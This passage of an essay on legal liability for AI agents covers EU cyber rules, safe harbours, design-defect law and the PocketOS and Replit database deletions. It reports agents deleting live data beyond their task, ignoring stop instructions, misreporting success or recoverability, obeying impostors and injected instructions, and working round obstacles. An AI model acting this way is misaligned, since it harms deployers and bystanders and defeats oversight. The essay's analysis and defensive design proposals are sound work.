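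The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and for a severe incident, it is due within a month.

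Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform (SRP), which is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If attackers used prompt injection to take over customers' agents, the developer would probably have to report it. If an agent made a mistake with no attacker involved, the developer would have to report it only if it counted as a severe incident, and it is less clear whether it would.

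The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) confirms that the guidance changed no date. A product already on sale by then is exempt from the main duties until its maker substantially modifies it. That exemption may not last long for agents, because developers often add new tools, and a feature that increases the security risk can count as a substantial modification. Even then, according to Orrick, the maker need not bring the whole product up to the new standard.

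Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, regulators can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines do not compensate victims, such as a firm whose database an agent has deleted. Victims must rely on other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer may be liable for damage caused by missing security updates. Complying with the Act does not make a manufacturer immune from such claims.

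### Secure design in an agent

Most secure-by-design guidance is about keeping intruders out. An agent already has a valid key, so its developer also has to limit what the agent can do with it. The established principles translate into features like these:

| Feature | How it could work in an agent | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege by default | A new agent can read files but cannot change or delete anything until the deployer grants that permission | Limits the damage from any mistake or attack |
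| Confirmation before destructive acts | The program around the model holds a delete command until a person approves it | Gives someone a chance to stop an irreversible mistake |
| Isolation | The agent works on a copy of the data, with no route to live systems | Lets the deployer check the result before using it |
| Logs | The system records each command and the credential used, in a place the agent cannot alter | Helps a victim or a court to find the cause |
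| Revocable credentials | The agent has its own short-lived key, which the deployer can cancel at once | Stops a misbehaving agent without locking out staff |

The program around the model should enforce these limits. If the developer only tells the model to ask before deleting, an injected instruction may cause it to delete without asking. A program that blocks unapproved delete commands doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

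In their joint guidance on agents, announced by CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners likewise recommend strict control of privileges, strong identity management and continuous monitoring. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions. Limiting approval to those actions also makes people less likely to approve requests without reading them. In July the Australian Signals Directorate added advice on recording agents' actions and being able to halt them.

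This advice is voluntary, and much of it leaves the details to each organisation. NIST has begun work on something more precise, including an AI Agent Standards Initiative launched early in 2026, a request for information about securing agents, and a concept paper on agents' identities (Pillsbury, 2026). Until this work produces standards that an auditor can check, a company could claim to follow "strict privilege controls" while giving its agent almost any permission.

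### Safe harbours for software and AI

*Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) explains that the 2023 strategy paired its safe harbour with a standard of care, which defines how much effort the law requires.

The best-known proposal is *Standards for Software Liability* by Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, he calls software liability the "third rail" of cybersecurity policy because it is so dangerous to touch. He argues that negligence, warranty and product liability all depend on the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" In his view, frameworks such as NIST's can't settle it because they describe a company's process and include too little about the resulting product.

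His proposal has three parts. A minimum standard, drawing on the non-profit MITRE's list of common software weaknesses, would make a vendor liable for familiar flaws it should have found and fixed. Courts would assess less obvious flaws as they assess defects in cars and other products. A safe harbour would protect a vendor with a sound development process from liability for flaws very hard to detect.

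Schneier (2024) welcomes the idea in *On Software Liabilities*. In a comment on the post, reader Robert Thau objects that recognising a type of flaw is easier than finding every instance of it, because some flaws appear only under unusual conditions. His objection is a fair reason not to make the minimum standard too long.

The objection is weaker for agents, because many of the precautions are visible features. A tester can check in minutes whether an agent in its default settings deletes a database without asking, or whether the owner can revoke the agent's key. A minimum standard could start with these features. It could require a limit on the damage a prompt injection can do, but it should not require immunity to such attacks.

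Supporters of broader protection want certainty, and an article on Lawfare argues that developers would adopt good practices if doing so guaranteed freedom from liability. It compares this with American copyright law, under which online services avoid liability for users' infringing material by following set rules, such as removing it when notified. Nearly all of them comply. A safe harbour for AI agents would offer less certainty, because a developer cannot be as sure that it has "adequately tested" an agent as a service can be that it has removed a file. Companies would end up in court over the meaning of the safe harbour instead.

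The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how they designed and tested the model and document its known failures. Reckless developers would get no protection.

The RISE Act rewards disclosure more than safety. A developer could disclose that its system sometimes makes a dangerous mistake, leave the mistake unfixed and keep its immunity, as long as it was not reckless. The bill would probably not cover coding agents, because programmers generally have no professional licence. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

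California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. In an early version, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Specialist certifiers could revise their tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, who might then compete by being lenient. California did not enact the bill that year.

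The effect of a safe harbour depends on what it requires, as the invented example shows. Suppose a developer gets complete immunity by spending $1,000 a year per customer on documenting its development process, and this paperwork does nothing to prevent deletions. The developer does the paperwork but omits the confirmation step, which would cost another $4,000 without reducing its liability. Strangers bear an expected loss of $20,000, and the total yearly cost is $21,000. If the safe harbour requires the confirmation step instead, the total falls to $9,000, of which strangers still bear $5,000 without compensation.

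Even a good standard becomes outdated. Suppose someone later invents an automatic check that costs $500 a year and cuts the remaining chance of deletion from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would prevent $4,000 of expected loss, so a liable developer would install it. A developer that was immune because it followed the standard could wait for the standard to change. An outdated standard can also block new methods. A rule written when every coding agent asked before running a command might have stopped Anthropic from later using a classifier to review most commands, whether or not the classifier was safer.

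Ohio's 2018 data breach law gives a business a defence to certain claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. When the framework changes, the business generally has a year to conform to the new version. A year is a long time in the development of AI agents, but the deadline at least prevents a company from relying indefinitely on compliance with an outdated version.

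Musser (2025) observes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that most proposals focus on when a developer should be liable and neglect what happens once one is. A bad update to a popular agent could harm many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Fear of ruinous damages is a better reason to cap the total or require insurance than to leave every victim uncompensated.

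A company that follows a good standard should therefore get some legal protection, but not immunity. American courts already treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, which a jury may accept or reject. A statute could strengthen that evidence by presuming that a developer took reasonable care if an independent tester had recently checked the agent's default settings. The claimant could still win by showing that the developer had ignored a cheap precaution, such as the $500 check. The presumption should not cover a developer that knew of a dangerous flaw and left it unfixed.

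## When is an agent's design defective?

No American statute specifies whether an agent that deletes databases without asking is defectively designed. A judge or jury has to decide under product liability law, which courts developed for bottles, power tools and cars. The law does not require products to be perfectly safe, and in many states a claimant has to identify a practical change that would have made the product safer. That is fairly easy when an agent lacks a confirmation step, but much harder when the danger comes from something the model has learned and nobody knows how to remove.

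### From exploding bottles to alternative designs

In 1944 the California Supreme Court upheld an award to Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that the maker should pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. The reasons, according to SCOCAblog's essay *The platform is the product*, are that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot and can insure against the injuries that remain. The court adopted this view in 1963, in a case about a power tool.

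Two years later the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included a similar rule in its Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm to users or their property caused by a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to them. California extended this protection to bystanders in 1969. That extension would help a stranger whose server an agent damages, if the court treats the data on it as property.

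Section 402A did not explain how to recognise a bad design. Courts drew on its official commentary to develop the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for exploding bottles but badly for obvious dangers, such as an unguarded blade, and for complex products about which consumers have no definite expectations. Herbosch sees a similar difficulty with agents, because everyone knows that they make mistakes, and developers can lower expectations further by publishing warnings.

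California added a second test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a loader on sloping ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had safety features such as stabilising legs. The court held that a claimant could win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant could show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under this second test, the developer of an agent would have to justify leaving out a confirmation step. That helps claimants, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

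The Third Restatement (1998) moved the burden of proof back to the claimant. To show a design defect under section 2(b), the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and that its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". Some states follow this rule, while others keep the consumer test or combine the two. The European Union's test is based on the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it is closer to the older American consumer test.

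### Manufacturing defects and warnings

A product has a manufacturing defect, rather than a design defect, when it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. If a corrupted download left some customers without the confirmation step the developer built, those customers would have a strong manufacturing defect claim. A product can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings, for example if an agent's developer failed to tell customers that the agent's automatic file copies don't protect databases.

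Warnings are much cheaper than redesign, so developers would prefer to rely on them. Herbosch suggests that the developer of an agent seen as unsafe may be able to avoid product liability by warning about its risks. Part of the Second Restatement's commentary supports this, but it concerned products that nobody could make safe, such as the rabies vaccine of the time. The Third Restatement's commentary is stricter about avoidable dangers. A maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than leave a significant part of it to a warning.

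The Texas Supreme Court applied that principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and it exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this mistake and pictured a worker thrown into the air. The mechanic still won because other manufacturers were using a safer design. People forget warnings, misread them or never see them. A warning about an agent may reach the manager who buys it but not the employee who gives it a task, and it will not reach a stranger whose server the agent damages.

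### The confirmation step under the Hand formula

Courts often use reasoning from negligence law to decide whether an alternative design is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

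In the invented example, B is the $4,000 yearly cost of the confirmation step. It should be compared with the loss the step prevents, because the step does not remove the whole risk. The step cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 deletion from 2% to 0.5%, which prevents $15,000 of expected loss (1.5% of $1,000,000). A developer that leaves it out saves $4,000 by exposing other people to an extra $15,000 of expected loss, which looks unreasonable.

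If a customer keeps a backup, the loss falls to $100,000 and the step prevents only $1,500 of expected loss. The developer may argue that sensible customers keep backups, but it sells the same agent to careless ones too, and the step is worth its average cost unless more than about 81% of all customers keep backups. The developer could also let customers with backups turn the step off. A customer's backup doesn't reduce the loss if the agent damages a stranger's system.

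The victim must also prove causation by showing that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented this particular deletion. The confirmation step would stop three deletions out of four, so the victim should succeed. Suppose instead that better training would cost $1,000 a year per customer and save $6,000 by preventing 30% of deletions. A careful developer would pay for it, but no victim could show that it would probably have saved their own database. Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. The victim would then receive $300,000.

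Courts rarely have figures this neat, so they rely on evidence such as competitors' products, internal test results and records of earlier accidents. If rival agents already ask for confirmation before deleting a database, their developers have shown that asking is practical.

### What went wrong in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, free open-source software for running a personal AI agent, with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had email, a chat account, long-term memory and unrestricted permission to run commands. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted.

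In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It should have asked its owner to confirm this, but it asked the researcher, who approved twice. After the reset, the owner had to reinstall the software. The agent reported success, although the email was still on the provider's server.

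Other agents gave private emails to strangers. One refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. In a chat channel, another agent recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the impostor's account number had not changed. When the impostor opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the copied name and deleted its own files.

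Many of these failures have fairly ordinary remedies:

| Failure | Safer design | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reset its email setup at a stranger's request | Only the owner can approve destructive actions, and a narrower tool deletes single emails | Would probably have prevented it |
| Agent obeyed an impostor | The program around the model checks the account number before any privileged command | Would have stopped this trick, but not someone who had taken over the owner's account |
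| Agent gave private emails to strangers | The program releases emails only to people the owner has approved | Would have prevented most of the disclosures |
| Agents left conversations and background programs running indefinitely | Limits on time and spending apply by default | Would have limited the waste |
| Agent followed harmful instructions that a researcher had added to an outside document | The program blocks powerful actions after the agent reads outside text | Would have limited the damage, but not made the model immune |

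Shapira and colleagues also distinguish between failures that better engineering could fix and those that stem from how current models work. They put prompt injection in the second group but accept that some problems belong partly to both.

In court, the study would be good evidence that these dangers are foreseeable. It gives no failure rates, so it cannot supply the probability in the Hand formula. A developer could also fairly blame the researchers for giving the agents unrestricted command access, which a careful business would not do. But OpenClaw's defaults are open to criticism too. According to the study, OpenClaw on a personal computer can reach all the user's files, credentials and services unless the user prevents it. Someone harmed by that default might still have no product liability claim, because people who give software away may not count as commercial sellers.

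### Inattentive users, prompt injection and unexplained behaviour

A confirmation step protects nobody if people approve every request without reading it. Herbosch notes that humans are poor at watching a routine process for long periods, and argues that courts should therefore slightly relax the standard of care for deployers in such jobs. If courts do so, the design has to provide more of the protection. In the example, the step would be worth its cost if people stopped at least one bad deletion in five. They may stop fewer than that if the agent asks them to approve every trivial command. The developer could make the agent ask less often, and could also hold deleted data for a week so that anyone can restore it, even if nobody was paying attention when the agent deleted it.

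Inattention should therefore not excuse the developer entirely. *Barker* covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and developers can easily foresee that a busy programmer will click "approve".

The law on car crashes could help courts decide prompt injection cases. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in a collision, even though they cannot prevent every collision. Lawyers call this crashworthiness, and some scholars would extend it to software. A victim of prompt injection could then argue that an agent reading emails from the public should not also have been able to delete a database. The victim would not have to describe a model that ignores every planted instruction, which nobody can build. The developer could answer that such limits make the agent less useful, and the court would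 have to count that against the proposed limits.

The hardest case is harmful behaviour that developers cannot explain or train away. The claimant can't point to a better training method, because none exists, but can still propose a change outside the model, such as tighter permissions or a delay before irreversible actions. Herbosch would also let courts consider a version without AI, especially where traditional methods already work well. Many courts would resist this, since a product without an agent's main advantages is hardly an alternative design for an agent.

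Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a court could find a design defective even without a safer alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning very dangerous and of little value, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A useful coding agent is unlikely to meet that test. If a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and the agent still deletes a database, the victim will usually bear the loss under design-defect law. In the invented example, that is the $5,000 of expected loss that remains after the developer adds the confirmation step.

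### Is bad training data a manufacturing defect?

Herbosch would move some of that remaining loss to the developer by treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. The argument depends on defining the product as only the finished model, meaning the numbers and operations that turn an input into an output. Training then resembles a factory process, and the data resembles a raw material. A developer would be liable for using bad data even if it had checked the data carefully. Herbosch favours this result partly because strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to improve their agents.

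The objection is that everything a model learns is part of its design. Developers choose the data, the training method and the behaviour they reward, and every customer receives the same model. There is no blueprint apart from the training for the model to depart from. Herbosch acknowledges this broader view of the product and accepts that the old categories fit AI awkwardly.

A model can have a manufacturing defect even if every copy is the same, because the test is whether the product differs from what its maker intended. If a contaminated ingredient spoils a whole batch of food, every tin has a manufacturing defect. Similarly, if a developer's written standards require it to exclude data from a certain source and an attacker slips some in, the resulting model departs from the developer's plan. So does a model trained on a set of safe and dangerous commands whose labels a contractor accidentally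 reversed.

Herbosch's proposal is persuasive for corrupted or mislabelled data, but it would not cover most of what agents do wrong. An agent that misjudges an ambiguous request may have learned from accurate data that the developer selected deliberately. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a claimant could argue that any departure from them is a manufacturing defect. Courts would probably reject that argument, because it would impose strict liability for almost every error. It would also discourage developers from publishing such documents. Herbosch's less ambitious alternative is for courts to apply the reasonable-alternative-design test more strictly.

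### Are chatbots and apps products?

The Third Restatement lets courts treat intangible things as products if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible goods. Judges in recent cases about chatbots and social media have disagreed about how broadly to apply this test.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. A company whose model runs inside another firm's agent could face a similar claim. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026,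 so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a group of California lawsuits over ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review, a February 2026 court order combined twelve cases whose plaintiffs blame a "sycophantic design", missing safety features and rushed testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the group. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families who did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

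The social-media cases have gone further. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman said that Instagram, YouTube and other platforms had addicted her as a child. SCOCAblog reports that the Los Angeles judge dismissed her product liability claims, reasoning that platforms are intangible services and that everyone uses them differently. Her negligence claim went to trial, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their platforms. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. By mid-July both companies had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

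Other judges have been more willing to apply product law. In the federal social-media litigation, the court declined to classify whole platforms but held that particular functions could be products. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog argues that this approach is right because a platform's built-in features are the same for every user, even though the content differs.

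Looking at one function at a time would suit agents well, because a court could decide whether the default handling of delete commands is defective without classifying everything else the agent does. Causation is also less complicated when an agent's own command deletes a database than in the chatbot cases, where a person usually acts between the conversation and the harm. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, for example, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

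The verdict against Meta and YouTube also shows that a claimant can challenge a design through negligence alone. But the claimant then loses the advantage of *Barker*, under which the maker may have to justify its design.

Lawsuits about agents have so far relied on claims other than defective design. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its statements about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits mention agents that commit computer crimes, and that Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In November, several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents acting outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order to stop the conduct, so even a win might not settle when an agent's design is defective.

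### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify them as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

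*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake Andersson, describes several ways to prove a claim under the bill. The claimant could identify a reasonable alternative design or show that the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. Developers could also be liable for inadequate warnings and broken promises about quality. Under another provision, developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, even if they had taken all possible care. Read broadly, this provision could make the alternative-design test almost irrelevant, because claimants could argue instead that the agent was unreasonably dangerous.

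The bill would also let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong. The accident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and not be due solely to other causes. American courts already allow similar reasoning in cases such as the sudden failure of a new car's brakes. This inference would help victims who can't reconstruct an agent's decisions. But a deleted database does not always point to a defect, because the deployer may have given the agent a vague instruction or the wrong key. The inference would be strongest if the agent had ignored an explicit restriction.

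Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, although an insolvent company will seldom have much to pay. If the developer is solvent and in court, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system.

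This would give businesses a reason to choose developers that can pay. But it seems too generous to a deployer that was merely careless, for example by giving an agent far more access than its task required. A victim might still sue that deployer for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

The bill would have its greatest effect on contracts. It would make unenforceable any term between a developer and a deployer that waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability". A firm whose agent had deleted its database could challenge a clause like Timberline's, which capped damages at the licence fee, and seek its full loss. A cap that two large companies had negotiated might still count as reasonable. A small firm that had clicked to accept standard terms would have a stronger case against the cap, particularly if the developer had saved $4,000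 by leaving out the confirmation step.

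## When does the business or person running the agent pay?

A business that runs an agent can lose its own data and then face claims from customers who depended on that data. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments, was in that position in April 2026. A harmed customer could argue that the business was careless, that its system made a statement or contract on its behalf, or that the agent's mistake should be treated like an employee's. If the business has to pay, its contract with the developer usually makes it hard to recover the money.

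### The PocketOS and Replit deletions

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found a key in an unrelated file and sent one delete command, which erased the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

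On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. But Crane had raised the alarm on X within ten minutes of the deletion and was still waiting for an answer 30 hours later. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend's disruption for PocketOS and the rental firms.

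Four companies could have prevented it:

| Company | What it controlled | A precaution that might have worked |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task, the agent's written rules, the files it could read, and any backups kept elsewhere | Keep the key out of the agent's reach, or keep a recent separate backup |
| Cursor | The program around the model, including when it asks for approval | Hold delete commands until a person approves them |
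| Anthropic | The model's training | Train the model to stop and ask |
| Railway | The powers of each key, the delete command and the hosted backups | Offer narrower keys, or delay deletions |

Railway decided what a valid key could do, though it neither built nor deployed the agent. Crane says he created the key to manage web domains and nothing warned him that it could delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create keys confined to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. Neither kind of key was limited to managing domains, so one confined to PocketOS's live project might still have deleted the live database.

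Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but they could not undo one made by a program. A Railway employee explained this in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, and pointed out that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness, but the claimant could use the website's earlier delay to show that the precaution was practical.

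In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which both builds and hosts software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the agent, said he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. It is harder to blame the deployer in this case because Replit controlled most of what Cursor and Railway controlled between them, and Lemkin had not left an access key exposed.

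Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. PocketOS's agent produced what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. Such a confession is poor evidence of why an agent acted, because the model generates it afterwards in answer to a question. A log of the commands is more useful. The confession quotes one of the agent's rules, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Read strictly, that rule did not cover deleting a storage volume.

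### Was the deployer careless?

Much of the online reaction blamed Crane, as the title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), suggests. If a rental firm that turned customers away on the Saturday sued PocketOS for negligence, it could criticise PocketOS's choice of agent, the access PocketOS gave the agent and its supervision of the agent.

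The choice of agent is the hardest to fault, since PocketOS was paying for a leading model in a popular tool. But Crane's post also lists earlier failures by Cursor agents, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. That list helps Crane's case against Cursor, but it would also help the rental firm argue that he should have been more careful. Deployers will find it increasingly hard to call such accidents unforeseeable. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.

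On access, the rental firm would say that PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could read it. Crane says he didn't know how powerful it was. Negligence depends on what a reasonable business would have found out, and a jury could decide either way because the hosting company itself admits the key's powers were unclear. PocketOS relied largely on written instructions to supervise the agent, and a model may fail to follow them.

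The missing backup is a stronger ground for holding PocketOS liable. In the invented example, a separate backup was the cheapest way for the firm to protect its own database. One would have protected PocketOS's customers too, because their records are in PocketOS's database. The rental firm would not have to prove anything about AI, since a failed disk could have destroyed the same data. PocketOS could reply that it had trusted the backups Railway offered, but Crane himself quotes the sentence in Railway's documentation that says wiping a volume deletes them.

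Even a careless deployer may escape this claim, because a day's lost bookings are a purely financial loss. The rental firm would then depend on its subscription contract with PocketOS, which might well cap liability too.

### What the agent says and signs

Deployers have a weaker defense when an agent gives a customer false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision doesn't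 bind American courts and concerned a simple misstatement to a consumer.

American legislatures settled the basic rule for contracts decades ago. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. According to the legal blogger profhoffman, this makes the agent's acts legally the deployer's.

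Who should pay is less clear when an agent agrees to something its user never wanted. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment.

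*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) puts more weight on the other party's position. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person is bound if their own conduct led someone to reasonably believe the agent could act for them. A company that advertises a purchasing agent to its suppliers will usually have to honour the orders it places. A supplier that receives an overnight promise of $31,000 from an unknown individual's assistant has more reason to check. Neither doctrine helps the rental firm, because deleting a volume is not a statement or a contract.

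### Employees, contractors and *Mobley v. Workday*

If a PocketOS employee had carelessly deleted the database while working, PocketOS would have been vicariously liable for any negligence claim the rental firm could prove against that employee, even if PocketOS had chosen and trained the person well. If an independent contractor had deleted it, PocketOS would usually have been liable only for its own carelessness. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by asking whether the hirer controls how the work is done or only the result.

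An agent resembles both an employee and a contractor. Its user can interrupt and redirect it at any moment, as an employer can, but it normally picks its own steps, as a contractor does. The reasons behind the contractor rule fit agents badly, though. A contractor is a separate business that can set a price for the risk, buy insurance and pay damages. An agent can do none of these, so if courts treated it as a contractor, the victim could sue only the developer.

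*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only sold software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, allowed Mobley's discrimination claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to it. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants without giving its maker any part in the decision. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

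The ruling makes it harder for vendors to sell automated decisions and leave their customers liable for them. But it is based on civil rights statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and it came before any finding that Workday had discriminated. It would not easily make Cursor liable to a rental firm for a deleted booking. It also doesn't protect deployers, since an employer that appoints an agent still has its own duty not to discriminate.

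### "The AI did it"

Air Canada's defence would also fail in California, where AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. Lee and colleagues stress that the law is narrow. It doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. If the rental firm sued under Californian law, PocketOS could argue that Railway and Cursor were mostly to blame, but not that it owed nothing because the agent had acted alone. The rental firm would still have to prove negligence.

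Gervais and Nay explain why the defence is weak even without such a statute. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court can therefore treat an agent's actions as evidence about the choices of the people who designed and deployed it, without deciding whether the agent intended anything.

They also ran experiments on how agents respond to obstacles. In 50 trials in which one approach after another failed, the agents never abandoned their assigned goal. Some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. In a separate negotiation experiment, agents invented constraints to gain an advantage. These were artificial tests, and Claude Code designed and ran them with little human steering. But they are relevant to PocketOS, where the agent also met an obstacle and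 found its own way around it. A deployer that knows agents do this can't easily call the general danger a surprise, and neither can Cursor or Anthropic, which know far more about it.

### Three theories applied to PocketOS

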